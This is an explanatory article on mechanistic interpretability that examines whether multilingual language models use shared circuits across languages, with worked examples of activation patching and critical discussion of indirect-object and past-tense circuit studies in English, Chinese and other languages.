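# Whether language models reuse the same circuit for one task across different languages

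## What a circuit is and how circuits are compared across languages

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that can continue text in many languages. Given the start of a sentence in English or Spanish, it will usually produce a verb that agrees with the subject. It may use the same internal parts to do this in both languages, or it may have learned separate parts for each. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computations a trained network performs, study this by locating the parts that do a task in each language and comparing them.

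*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) points out that findings and safety methods developed in one language may carry over to others if the languages share circuits. If they don't, work done in English may fail in other languages. Most of the evidence comes from small, openly released models with roughly 0.5 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), because anyone can inspect and alter their internals.

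### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Words are often split inconsistently. For example, Spanish "como" (I eat) can be one token, while "meto" (I put) is split into "met" and "o". At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token.

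Each token enters the model as a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens next in the terms most circuit research now uses. Every position in the text has a running vector, called the residual stream, and each component reads from that vector and adds its result back in. The stream does no processing itself and only carries information between components.

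Two kinds of component write to it. Attention heads move information between positions. Up to some normalisation, a head working at position i adds this to the stream:

output at i = sum over positions j up to i of a(i, j) × x(j) × W

Here x(j) is the residual stream at position j, a(i, j) is the share of the head's attention that falls on that position (the shares add up to 1), and W is a learned matrix that determines what the head copies. For agreement, a head might copy the information that the subject is plural to the position where the model predicts the verb. The other kind of component, the feed-forward layer or MLP, processes each position separately. Each of its neurons responds to some pattern in the incoming vector and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by the strength of the response.

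After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score per vocabulary token, called the logit. Probabilities are proportional to e raised to the logit, so adding the same constant to every logit changes nothing, and a single logit is hard to interpret alone. Researchers therefore use the logit difference, the score of the right token minus the score of a wrong one. A difference of 3 between "has" and "have" makes "has" about twenty times as probable. Because the final vector is a sum, the logit difference is also a sum, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows how to calculate the direct share from each head and each MLP. These shares don't include a head's effects through later components, so researchers have to intervene on the model to measure those.

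### Circuits and the methods that find them

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) describes a circuit as the path through a model's heads and MLPs that computes some behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adopts a more modest working definition, in which a circuit is a small set of components and the links between them that can do a task nearly as well as the whole model. The circuit a researcher finds depends on how they draw the graph of components, select connections and measure success.

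The size of the circuits their search finds depends heavily on a threshold they chose. Pythia-410m, one of the small models they studied, has 384 attention heads (24 layers of 16) and 80,581 possible connections between components. The search deletes a connection whenever doing so shifts the model's output by less than the threshold. About 4% of the connections survive at the setting they settled on. Moving to the next threshold up or down on their scale changes a circuit's size by a factor of two or three, and nothing in the model marks one of these sizes as the true one.

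Researchers test a circuit by ablating the rest of the model, which means removing the other components' contributions, and measuring how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. They call the closeness of this match faithfulness. Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, which can push the model into states that never occur in ordinary use. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a set of texts. A third method, one form of activation patching, substitutes the component's output from a run on a different, carefully chosen text.

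### Activation patching on one agreement pair

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, used pairs of English sentence openings that differ only in the number of the subject. One opening has "executive", then a relative clause ("that embarrassed…"), and calls for "has". Its partner has "executives" and calls for "have". Two inputs that differ only in the property under study form a minimal pair. By convention one is "clean" and the other "corrupted", although both are good English. The procedure takes three runs (the numbers here are invented for the example):

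1. Run the model on the singular opening and save the output of every component. The logit of "has" minus the logit of "have" is 3.
2. Run it on the plural opening. "Have" now leads, and the same difference is −2.
3. Run it on the plural opening again, but overwrite the output of one attention head with the output saved from the singular run, and let all later components recompute. The difference is now 1.

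The recovery score places the third result on a scale between the other two:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 3/5 = 0.6

That one head closed 60% of the gap. Repeating the third run for every head and averaging over many pairs gives an importance score for each head in each layer. A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which applies a similar score to a non-transformer model, notes that values can fall outside this range. A head with a negative score pushes towards the wrong answer.

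The measured recovery depends on the metric. For the same three runs, the probability of "has" against "have" is 0.95, 0.12 and 0.73, which gives a recovery of about 0.73, compared with 0.6 for the logit difference. If the metric is only which verb is more likely, recovery is complete. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust the logit difference most because components add to logits, so the measured contribution of one component doesn't depend on what the others are doing. They also warn that because the corrupted run strongly favours the wrong verb, a patch that merely damages the model can look helpful. In the example, a patch that left the model with no preference between the verbs would score 0.4.

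Results also depend on how the researcher corrupts the input. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL, comparing random noise added to the subject of the sentence with swapping the subject for a similar one. Noise produced a clear peak of importance in MLPs around layer 16, which was barely visible with the swap. They recommend swapping because noise may break the mechanism being studied.

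Patching clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions can give different results. If the behaviour needs two heads together, restoring one alone has no effect, so only corrupting a head reveals its role. If either head is enough, the other compensates when one is corrupted, so only restoring a head reveals its role. Some models also have backup heads that take over when the usual head fails. Ferrando and Costa-jussà patched from clean to corrupted, while Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) patched from corrupted to clean in *The Same but Different*, a comparison of English and Chinese. Either choice is defensible, but a circuit found one way in English should not be compared with a circuit found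 the other way in Chinese.

Another limitation of patching is that it finds only the components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. Both sentences in a Spanish minimal pair are in Spanish, so patching between them doesn't reveal what makes the model answer in Spanish. To find where the model stores the language of the text, Heimersheim and Nanda describe patching from an Italian prompt into its English equivalent instead. An agreement circuit therefore includes the components that handle number, but not those that determine the language. Two such circuits can match completely while other parts of the model treat the languages quite differently.

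### Why another language is a hard test

Researchers can test a circuit found in English on new English sentences, but many tokens will recur. A head might respond to particular words such as "has" and "have" rather than to grammatical number, and more English sentences would not always reveal this. Switching to Spanish changes nearly every token but keeps the task the same, and switching to Chinese changes even the script. A component that performs the same function across these languages is unlikely to depend on particular words.

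Earlier findings supported opposite predictions about how such tests would turn out. Zhang and colleagues note that language models often reuse circuitry for tasks that people would not consider the same, which suggests that languages would share a circuit. They also note that neural networks frequently split what people consider one concept according to its surface form, which suggests that each language would have its own.

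Patching usually requires two inputs that line up token by token, which is hard to arrange across languages. Gidi and colleagues kept only verbs whose two forms differ in the last token alone. They could use "meto" and "metes", which both begin with "met", but not "conozco" and "conoces", which split in different places. Ferrando and Costa-jussà chose Google's Gemma models partly because their vocabulary of 256,000 tokens gives many non-English words a token of their own. These comparisons therefore cover only the parts of each language that tokenize conveniently. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the circuit depends heavily on how one defines the minimal pairs, so a difference between two circuits may come from the prompts rather than the languages.

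Positive results could also arise if a model links "is" to its Spanish or Italian counterpart, as a dictionary does, without any general representation of grammatical number. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) tests this by scoring interventions on verb forms other than those used to find them. The effects largely held up, which counts against the dictionary explanation.

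### What "the same circuit" can mean

Claims that two languages share a circuit come in four strengths or kinds, and papers do not always keep them apart.

One claim is that the same components matter in both languages, meaning that the heads and MLPs with high importance scores in English also have high scores in Spanish. If so, removing those components should hurt performance in both languages. The components may still do different work in each, since one head could in principle carry grammatical number in English and something else in Spanish.

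*The components play the same roles.* Researchers compare what each component does, usually by looking at where a head attends and what it promotes in the output. When the task is to choose which of two people received a gift, for example, some heads detect the repeated name and others copy the remaining one. Gidi and colleagues summarise a head's role by how much of its attention goes to the subject pronoun, to the infinitive and to everything else. Matching roles support the claim that the model follows the same procedure in both languages, but the support is weaker when the roles are described coarsely, as they are with these three shares of attention.

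*The components carry the same signal.* Even if a head has the same location and role in both languages, it might write "plural" as one vector in English and another in Spanish, with different neurons reading each. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that a single direction in the outputs of one important head in Gemma 2B separated singular subjects from plural ones in both languages. A shared direction supports the claim that the languages use a common internal code. This evidence is only observational, though, because a direction can separate two groups of sentences without any later component using it.

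*A signal found in one language works in another.* This is cross-lingual transfer, and it requires an intervention. Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the direction they had found in English, added it to the head's output on Spanish sentences with singular subjects, and the model switched to plural verbs. Boguraev and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale, with fifteen languages and four models. They trained a direction a (of length 1) on one language and then, in another, replaced only the part of the residual stream that lies along it:

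new vector = b + (s·a − b·a) a

where b comes from the sentence under alteration and s from its partner in the minimal pair. The rest of b stays as it was. A trained direction might of course push any output around, so they ran controls. In one they kept the context but scored unrelated, ungrammatical continuations ("The man beside the car" followed by "dog" or "run"). In another they applied the direction to a different grammatical construction. Transfer between languages was higher than on either control.

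Successful transfer supports the most useful claim, that an intervention designed in one language will have the corresponding effect in another, but it does not imply the other claims. For example, a different attention head in each language could write the same direction, which would then transfer even though the two languages shared no components upstream of it. A head could also matter in both languages and still fail every transfer test.

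All four claims make sense inside one model. Between two models trained separately, say one on English and one on Chinese, only the comparison of roles still makes sense. A head's number within its layer is an arbitrary label, because the heads add their outputs independently and reordering them would change nothing. Elhage and colleagues observe that the residual stream has no privileged set of axes, so one could rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it without changing the model's behaviour. A direction in one model therefore has no counterpart in another unless someone first fits a map between the two spaces, and the fitting itself produces some of the agreement. Heads with the same role can also have different locations. In the Gemma family, for example, the head that writes subject number is head 7 of layer 13 in Gemma 2B, head 3 of layer 19 in Gemma 2 2B and head 6 of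 layer 22 in Gemma 7B. Gidi and colleagues studied six models without matching heads across them. They computed the similarity between languages within each model and compared only the resulting scores.

### Measuring overlap

One measure of the overlap between two circuits is the Jaccard score, which is the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose the English and Spanish circuits each have 20 attention heads and share 12. Together they contain 28 different heads, so the score is 12/28, or about 0.43.

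That score is well above what chance would give. Two random sets of 20 heads out of 384 share 20 × 20 / 384 heads on average, which is about one, for a Jaccard score near 0.03. They would share five or more in fewer than one in a hundred draws. The score also depends on circuit size, so a 20-head circuit that lies wholly inside a 40-head circuit scores only 0.5.

The other option, which Gidi and colleagues use, is to skip the cut-off and correlate the importance scores of all the heads. They turn each language's map into a list of scores and compute the Pearson correlation between the lists, which is 1 when the scores rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 when they are unrelated. They found that this separated strong from weak similarity more clearly than a Jaccard score on the top 20 heads, which ignores the difference between a crucial head and a marginal one.

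Correlation also has a weakness, because a few large values dominate it. Suppose one head scores 1 in both languages, each language has five heads of its own scoring 0.2, and the other 373 heads score zero. The correlation is 0.83, but the Jaccard score is 1/11, or 0.09. The correlation is more useful for seeing where most of the effect comes from, and the Jaccard score for seeing how much of the circuit is shared. Gidi and colleagues also drop the signs of the scores before correlating, so a head that helps in one language and hinders in the other counts as agreement.

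Random sets of heads are also a very easy baseline to beat, because some heads matter for almost any task and raise the overlap between any two circuits in the same model. A better comparison is with an unrelated task. Zhang and colleagues correlated how often each head was active on one task in English and in Chinese, and got 0.72. The same measure for two different tasks in English gave 0.48. The evidence for sharing is the difference of 0.24, which is a good deal smaller than 0.72 suggests. A score of 1 is also an unrealistic ceiling. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ran their search repeatedly on fresh samples of one task in Pythia-410m, the circuits did the same job but had an average Jaccard score of only 0.45 over their connections.

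## Indirect object identification in English and Chinese

The correlations of 0.72 and 0.48 come from an experiment on indirect object identification, or IOI. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The correct answer is always the name that appears once, and the likely mistake is to give the name that appears twice.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) made IOI a standard test case by identifying the attention heads that perform it in GPT-2 small, a 2019 English model with 12 layers of 12 heads. The prompts came from 15 templates filled with single-token names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

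### One sentence through GPT-2 small

The circuit has 26 heads. The label 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero. In the example sentence, most of the computation happens at the second "John" and at the final "to".

**Duplicate token heads** (0.1, 0.10 and 3.0) act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write to the residual stream that the name is repeated and where it occurred before.

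**Previous token heads** (2.2 and 4.11) act at "went", the word after the first "John". They attend one position back and record at "went" that the preceding word was "John".

**Induction heads** (5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9) use that record to attend from the second "John" to "went", the word that followed the first "John". In other contexts, induction heads help a model continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the last time. In IOI, their output provides more evidence that "John" is a repeat.

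**S-inhibition heads** (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; S stands for subject) act at the final "to". They attend to the second "John" and pass the information that it is a repeat to the name movers, whose attention then shifts away from "John".

**Name mover heads** (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) also act at "to". They attend to the names in the sentence and raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. Because of the inhibition, on average 59% of their attention goes to "Mary".

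**Negative name mover heads** (10.7 and 11.10) also attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to, which makes the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads limit the loss from confident mistakes.

The remaining eight heads are backups. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over the copying.

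The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the name itself ("avoid John") or its location ("avoid the name at that position"). To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' output from altered sentences. Reversing the location signal alone brought the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". Reversing the name signal alone only reduced it to 1.77. A simple sum fits all their conditions fairly well:

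logit difference ≈ 2.31 × location + 0.99 × name

Each signal counts as 1 when intact and −1 when reversed, and the name signal counts as 0 when it comes from a random name. The location signal therefore has more than twice the effect of the name signal. This matters for other languages because a signal about location needn't depend on vocabulary.

The circuit alone reaches 87% of the full model's logit difference, but it is incomplete. A targeted search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. Wang and colleagues also left the MLPs in place throughout, although the model can't do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are removed.

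The circuit seems to track repetition more than grammar. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to the prompts so that the recipient's name appeared twice, like the giver's. In one prompt, they put "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift of milk. GPT-2 small then preferred the giver's name 23% of the time, compared with less than 1% without the added sentence. A matching circuit in Chinese would therefore be good evidence of a shared way to find the unrepeated name, but much weaker evidence of a shared concept of an indirect object.

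### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output and lets everything downstream respond. It doesn't distinguish a head that writes the answer from a head that merely influences the one that does. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to test one link at a time, from a sender head to a chosen receiver:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". Save the output of every head on both.
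2. Run the original again with every head frozen at its saved output, except the sender, which gets its output from the three-name version. Let the MLPs recompute, and record the input that the receiver would now get.
3. Run the original once more, overwrite only the receiver's input with the recorded one, and measure how far the logit difference falls.

Wang and colleagues started with the final logits as the receiver and found the name movers. They then used the name movers' queries (the vectors that determine where a head attends) as the receiver and found the S-inhibition heads. Repeating this step led them back to the early layers.

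### The Chinese version in BLOOM

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model released in 2022. They used fifteen templates, had ChatGPT translate the templates and names into Chinese, and asked native speakers to check the translations. BLOOM preferred the right name on 100% of the English prompts and 95% of the Chinese ones. The right name was also the most likely next token on 96% of the English prompts and 93% of the Chinese ones. The similar scores make the comparison fair, because if BLOOM had often failed in Chinese, a different circuit there might only have reflected the failure.

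Path patching gave similar maps of important heads in the two languages. Zhang and colleagues then used Wang and colleagues' tests to sort the heads by role. For example, they fed the model random tokens and checked whether the proposed duplicate token heads attended to repeats. They found all six kinds of head described above but report no backup heads. Together, the two circuits contain 38 heads, including three duplicate token heads (0.9, 7.8 and 11.10) and eleven name movers in layers 18 to 21. Most of the 38 play the same role in both languages, and a minority belong to only one language's circuit. The same procedure on Qwen2-0.5B-instruct, another small multilingual model, produced English and Chinese circuits whose heads play the same roles.

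The minority of heads that appear in only one language's circuit are hard to interpret. A head that appears only in the English circuit may do something that Chinese doesn't need, or it may fall just above the cut-off in English and just below it in Chinese. Repeated searches on a single English task can also return noticeably different circuits, as the Pythia-410m results showed. Zhang and colleagues did not ablate the one-language IOI heads to test these explanations, though they ran such tests in their experiment on verb tense.

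The Chinese prompts also make circuit sharing easier than it might be in general. One of them reads 当玛丽和约翰去商店，约翰把小吃给了, word for word "when Mary and John go shop, John [object marker] snack gave". The marker 把 lets the snack come before the verb, so the prompt ends just before the recipient, as the English one does. The names come in the same order, and the repeated name is about as far from the end. If BLOOM relies on position as heavily as GPT-2 small does, a head that finds the earlier copy of a name could work in both languages without representing anything about their grammar. A language that usually places the recipient before the verb, such as Japanese, would be a harder test.

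### What the baseline of 0.48 does to the claim

The correlation of 0.72 comes from a different method, which Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, developed as a faster alternative to patching. It traces a prediction backwards through one ordinary run of the model and needs no corrupted sentence. Each vector y in the residual stream is a sum of incoming vectors, and the method scores each incoming vector z by how close it lies to the total:

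proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, 0)

Here ‖·‖ means the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing each proximity by their total gives shares that add up to 1. Suppose y = (4, 2) is the sum of (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). The proximities are 3, 2 and 1, so the shares are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. The algorithm keeps every contribution above a threshold and repeats the calculation on the vectors those contributions came from, until it reaches the input. A head counts as active on a prompt if the algorithm keeps at least one of its contributions.

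Zhang and colleagues used 50 prompts in each language and a threshold of 0.03, and correlated how often each head was active. The control task that gave the 0.48 figure was English verb tense ("Now I walk. Yesterday I also").

A correlation of 0.48 is high for two tasks with so little in common, and Ferrando and Voita's results suggest why. In GPT-2 small, several heads that aren't in Wang and colleagues' circuit appeared in nearly every route for IOI. Ferrando and Voita removed these generic heads from the comparison by subtracting the frequencies for the three-name sentences. This also removed the previous token heads, which are just as active when no name repeats. Zhang and colleagues correlated frequencies without this subtraction. They noticed that many of the heads common to English IOI and the control were also active in Chinese IOI, and suggested that these heads are important for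 a wide range of tasks.

The 0.72 correlation mixes heads that almost any text activates with heads that do the task, so it doesn't measure how much of the IOI circuit the two languages share. The overlap among the task heads alone could be higher or lower. Subtracting the three-name frequencies within each language before correlating would give a cleaner measure. The correlation between two batches of English IOI prompts would also be a useful baseline. If it were 0.75, English and Chinese would be almost as similar as two batches of English prompts, whereas a baseline of 0.95 would leave a real difference between the languages to explain.

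The baseline also depends heavily on the choice of control task. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* compared IOI with a task in which the model reads a short list of coloured objects and must name the colour of one of them. In GPT-2 Medium, 25 of 32 heads (78%) were the same for the two tasks. By contrast, the known GPT-2 small circuit for completing a date range with a later year shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit. With coloured objects as the control, the gap between 0.72 and the baseline might have been much smaller. The verb task may itself give a high baseline, since it also requires the model to reuse a word from earlier in the prompt.

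This weakens the claim by Zhang and colleagues that BLOOM uses "a single circuit" for one syntactic process, but it isn't evidence that BLOOM has separate circuits for English and Chinese. The role-by-role match from path patching is better evidence than the correlation, and it supports the view that BLOOM uses largely the same heads in both languages to pick one of several earlier words and copy it. Some of those heads probably do the same in tasks unrelated to giving.

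### Two models trained separately

A multilingual model might use the same heads for English and Chinese simply because it learned both together. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared GPT-2 small with a distilled version of the Chinese model CPM-Generate, which is a smaller model trained to imitate the original. GPT-2 small and the distilled model have the same architecture and number of parameters, but they learned from text in different languages.

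GPT-2 small preferred the right name on 99.5% of its prompts and CPM on 84.5%. The right name was the top prediction overall on 97.5% and 57.5%, so CPM can do the task but is clearly worse at it. Path patching found the following heads in CPM, shown beside those that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small:

| Role | GPT-2 small (English) | CPM, distilled (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | 1.8, 4.2 |
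| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 4.1, 5.5 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 7.0 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 8.9, 9.10, 11.7 |
| Lowers the logit of a name | 10.7, 11.10 | 11.2 |

The roles come in much the same order from early to late layers, and there is some causal evidence for them. When Zhang and colleagues ablated head 7.0 in CPM, the name movers promoted both names instead of mainly the correct one. The match isn't perfect, since head 11.7 promotes both names even in the intact model.

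In BLOOM, by contrast, a single head can serve two languages, and ablating it can damage both. GPT-2 small and CPM were trained separately, so their heads can only be compared by role. Head 5.5 is an induction head in both models, but that is a coincidence. Both models find the repeated name, steer attention away from it, and copy the remaining name, so they have converged on the same algorithm but do not reuse the same components.

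Zhang and colleagues report one difference. CPM has none of the negative name movers found in GPT-2 small. It has what they call a copy suppression head instead, which reads directly from the duplicate token heads and lowers the logit of the repeated name. Other work on English models suggests that language may not be the cause of this difference.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that the negative name movers in GPT-2 small are copy suppression heads. When earlier layers predict a word that has already occurred in the text, such a head attends back to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love", and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. Copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of the effect of head 10.7, one of these heads, on ordinary text. In IOI, the name movers predict "Mary", so the negative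 name movers suppress "Mary".

The remaining difference is that the heads that demote a name demote the right one in GPT-2 small and the wrong one in CPM. GPT-2 Medium, also an English model, behaves like CPM. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* reports that GPT-2 Medium's head 19.1 attends only to the second mention of the repeated name and demotes that name, and that path patching ranked this head as the most important in the circuit. Since two English models from one family differ in the same way, the difference between GPT-2 small and CPM probably has little to do with English and Chinese.

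Separate training runs might arrive at the same steps because of the architecture. Attention heads are well suited to matching a token with an earlier copy and to moving information between positions, and the algorithm requires little else of them. Ferrando and Voita found similar IOI routes in GPT-2 small and OPT-125m, another English transformer with the same number of layers and heads, which fits this explanation. The training text could also be the reason, since people repeat names and phrases in every language, and a model that detects repeats will predict them better. The induction heads in both models respond to repeats even in random tokens, so they appear to be general mechanisms rather than specific to IOI. Zhang and colleagues ask which regularities common to English and Chinese might produce the circuit, but they don't test any.

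Part of the agreement also comes from the task itself, since any model that solves IOI has to identify which name is repeated and output the other. But it doesn't have to do this by inhibition. In the coloured-objects task, GPT-2 Medium uses a repeated word as a positive signal for what to copy. The S-inhibition step is therefore the most informative point of agreement between GPT-2 small and CPM, and in CPM it depends on a single head.

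The search may also have favoured a match. Zhang and colleagues looked for roles that Wang and colleagues had already defined, using the tests designed to recognise them, and they give no faithfulness score for the CPM circuit. If CPM also relies on a mechanism that GPT-2 small lacks, they could easily have missed it.

### Shared heads with different signals

Zhang and colleagues tested IOI in only one pair of languages, on four models with roughly half a billion parameters or fewer. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, tested the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, using 800 prompts and two models, mGPT and Gemma-2 2B. They asked which heads are active and what makes each head attend where it does. For every head that attends strongly to a word, they split the residual stream into the contributions of earlier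 components along the directions the head reads. They then removed these contributions one at a time, starting with those that mattered most, until the attention fell below a threshold. The removed contributions are the signals the head depended on.

In both models, most of the same heads and MLPs were active in all four languages, which agrees with the BLOOM result, but the signals were less uniform. When Franco and colleagues grouped the circuits by these signals, prompts in the same language tended to fall in the same group. In mGPT, language affected the grouping less than the order of the two names, which can change the circuit even within English. In Gemma-2 2B, the circuits grouped by language, with no clear grouping by name order. Spanish and Portuguese mixed more than the other languages in mGPT, as one might expect of closely related languages. Franco and colleagues describe their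 multilingual results as suggestive because they cover only six pairs of languages.

Their measure may overstate the differences somewhat. It treats two signals as the same only if they run between the same components and along the same direction from a fixed set, so a slightly rotated signal can count as new. Still, the result is a reason not to infer too much from a list of shared heads, because a head can find the recipient in both English and Spanish while responding to partly different inputs in each.

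Zhang and colleagues patched only within each language, so they did not test whether a signal taken from an English sentence would work in a Chinese one. *Mandarin Wh-Indefinites Follow Nonveridicality in Multilingual LLMs, Unlike English any* (2026) examined a different English–Chinese pair, the conditions under which English allows "any" and Mandarin allows its counterpart 什么, and found a shared signal in only one of 11 models.

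## Past-tense verbs in English and Chinese

IOI requires the same operation in both languages, but verb tense does not. An English speaker talking about yesterday has to use the past form ("yesterday I walked"), even though "yesterday" already gives the time. Chinese verbs have no tense endings, so 走 (walk) looks the same after 现在 (now) and after 昨天 (yesterday). Neither system is unusual. *The Past Tense*, Dahl and Velupillai's chapter in the World Atlas of Language Structures, lists 134 languages that mark the past grammatically and 88 that don't.

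Zhang and colleagues used this difference to test what a multilingual model does when one language needs a step that the other doesn't. The model could have a separate circuit for each language, or use one circuit for both and add something for English.

### The task and the model

The English prompts follow the template "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", and the model should continue with "walked". The Chinese prompts are direct translations, such as 现在我走。昨天我也, and the model should repeat 走. Zhang and colleagues took regular English verbs from BIG-bench, a public collection of tests for language models, and had native speakers check the translations. They kept 62 verbs that are single tokens in both languages.

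They ran the experiment on Qwen2-0.5B-instruct, a 2024 model with 24 layers. BLOOM-560M, their main model for IOI, did better than Qwen in English, but its top prediction was the expected verb on only 12.9% of Chinese prompts. Qwen's top prediction was the expected verb on 25.8% of Chinese prompts and 58.1% of English prompts. Qwen also ranked the past form above the present form on 96.8% of English prompts. This comparison isn't possible in Chinese, because the verb has only one form.

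Zhang and colleagues first traced which heads were active, using the information flow method from their IOI comparison. Some early heads were active in both languages, but the late layers overlapped much less. In layers 19 and 20, almost no head was frequently active on the Chinese prompts. They suspected that the extra English activity in those layers was related to the past tense, and then identified three groups of components.

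### Copy heads, past-tense heads and late feed-forward layers

Zhang and colleagues looked for the heads that supply the verb itself by converting each head's output into scores over the vocabulary and adding up how strongly it promoted the verbs in the task. Three heads in layer 21 stood out (21.3, 21.4 and 21.13). These copy heads promote forms of the verb from the first sentence, along with words with similar spellings or related meanings, including synonyms and antonyms. When an English prompt contains "visit", they also promote 参观 and 访问, two Chinese verbs for visiting.

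In path patching, heads 19.4 and 19.5 had the most influence on the choice between past and present tense. Both heads promote past forms in general, such as "was", "were" and the past tense of verbs that don't appear in the prompt. Head 19.4 was often active in English but rarely in Chinese.

The third group is the feed-forward layers near the end of the model. Zhang and colleagues tested these because earlier work on English models had linked late feed-forward layers to past-tense formation.

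They ablated each group by setting its output to zero. For the heads, they measured how far the expected verb moved in the model's ranking of all possible next tokens:

| Removed | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Copy heads (21.3, 21.4, 21.13) | past form falls 142 places on average, present form falls 221 | verb falls 202 places |
| Past-tense heads (19.4, 19.5) | past form hardly moves, present form rises 83 places | verb rises 5 places |
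| Feed-forward layers 20–23 | past preferred to present on 47.44% of prompts, down from 97.44%; top-answer rate falls from 58.06% to 17.74% | top-answer rate falls from 25.08% to 24.19% |

In English, the model's top predictions without the copy heads are still mostly past-tense verbs, but largely general ones rather than the verb in the prompt. Without the past-tense heads, the model keeps the right verb, but the present form becomes the second most likely token. Qwen therefore chooses a verb and its tense at least partly separately, although Zhang and colleagues caution that the two are not entirely decoupled.

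They describe a route common to both languages, with an addition for English. In both, early heads process the prompt and the copy heads carry forward the earlier verb. In English, the past-tense heads also suppress the present form, and the late feed-forward layers help turn "walk" into "walked". These English-specific parts run among the shared ones, since the past-tense heads are two layers before the copy heads and the feed-forward layers sit on both sides of them.

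### How much the ablations show

The evidence is strongest for the copy heads, because removing the same three heads hurts performance in both languages. The size of the effect is harder to judge. Extreme cases can distort an average rank, and a single verb that fell 8,800 places would produce an average fall of 142 places across 62 verbs. Zhang and colleagues also give no figures for removing three other heads from the same layer, so it isn't clear how much of the damage is specific to these three.

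The ablation doesn't support Zhang and colleagues' description of the past-tense heads as crucial for completing the English task. Removing these heads left the correct past form at roughly the same rank, still above the present form. The heads widen the gap between the two forms, but Qwen can usually complete the task without them. Other components may compensate for their loss, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small, or the feed-forward layers may contribute most to producing the past tense even when the heads are intact.

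The feed-forward result has the largest contrast between the languages. The fairest comparison uses the top-answer rate, which exists for both. In English it fell from 36 of the 62 verbs to 11. The Chinese starting figure of 25.08% doesn't correspond to a whole number of verbs and is probably a slip for the 25.81% that Zhang and colleagues report elsewhere, which is 16 verbs. The ablation then took Chinese from 16 verbs to 15. (The English accuracies of 97.44% and 47.44% don't fit 62 verbs either. They do fit 76 and 37 out of 78, so that measurement may come from a slightly larger set.)

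The low Chinese success rate doesn't explain this contrast. If Chinese had lost correct answers at the English rate, it would have lost about 11 of the 16 instead of one. The low rate does limit what the experiment can show about the Chinese circuit. Qwen's top prediction differed from the expected verb on 46 of the 62 Chinese prompts, whereas BLOOM rarely failed on the Chinese IOI prompts. Some of Qwen's unexpected predictions may have been good Chinese. After 昨天我也, for example, a speaker could say 是, which makes the sentence mean roughly "so did I yesterday". If the traced prompts include these cases, the map of active heads partly describes how Qwen produces other words, which may partly explain why the late layers are quiet.

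### Copying a word or changing it

A more serious problem is that the English and Chinese tasks differ in more than grammar. In Chinese the model only has to repeat a verb from the prompt, while in English it has to produce the verb's past-tense form, which isn't in the prompt. Late feed-forward layers might matter for any task that requires producing a new word from a given one, whatever the language.

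The earlier work that led Zhang and colleagues to these layers gives good reason to think so. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) read off the model's provisional prediction after every layer on prompts like "Today I abandon. Yesterday I abandoned. Today I abolish. Yesterday I". The prediction was "abolish" at first and switched to "abolished" about two-thirds of the way through the model. A feed-forward layer typically caused the switch.

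They also took the vector that such a layer had added in GPT-2 Medium and inserted it while the model read strings of random words ending in a different verb. Although nothing in these strings indicated the past tense, for regular verbs the past form of the new verb rose from about seventh place to third among the model's predictions. It ranked first only 7.8% of the time. The vector therefore works, imperfectly, as an instruction to form the past tense of whatever verb is present.

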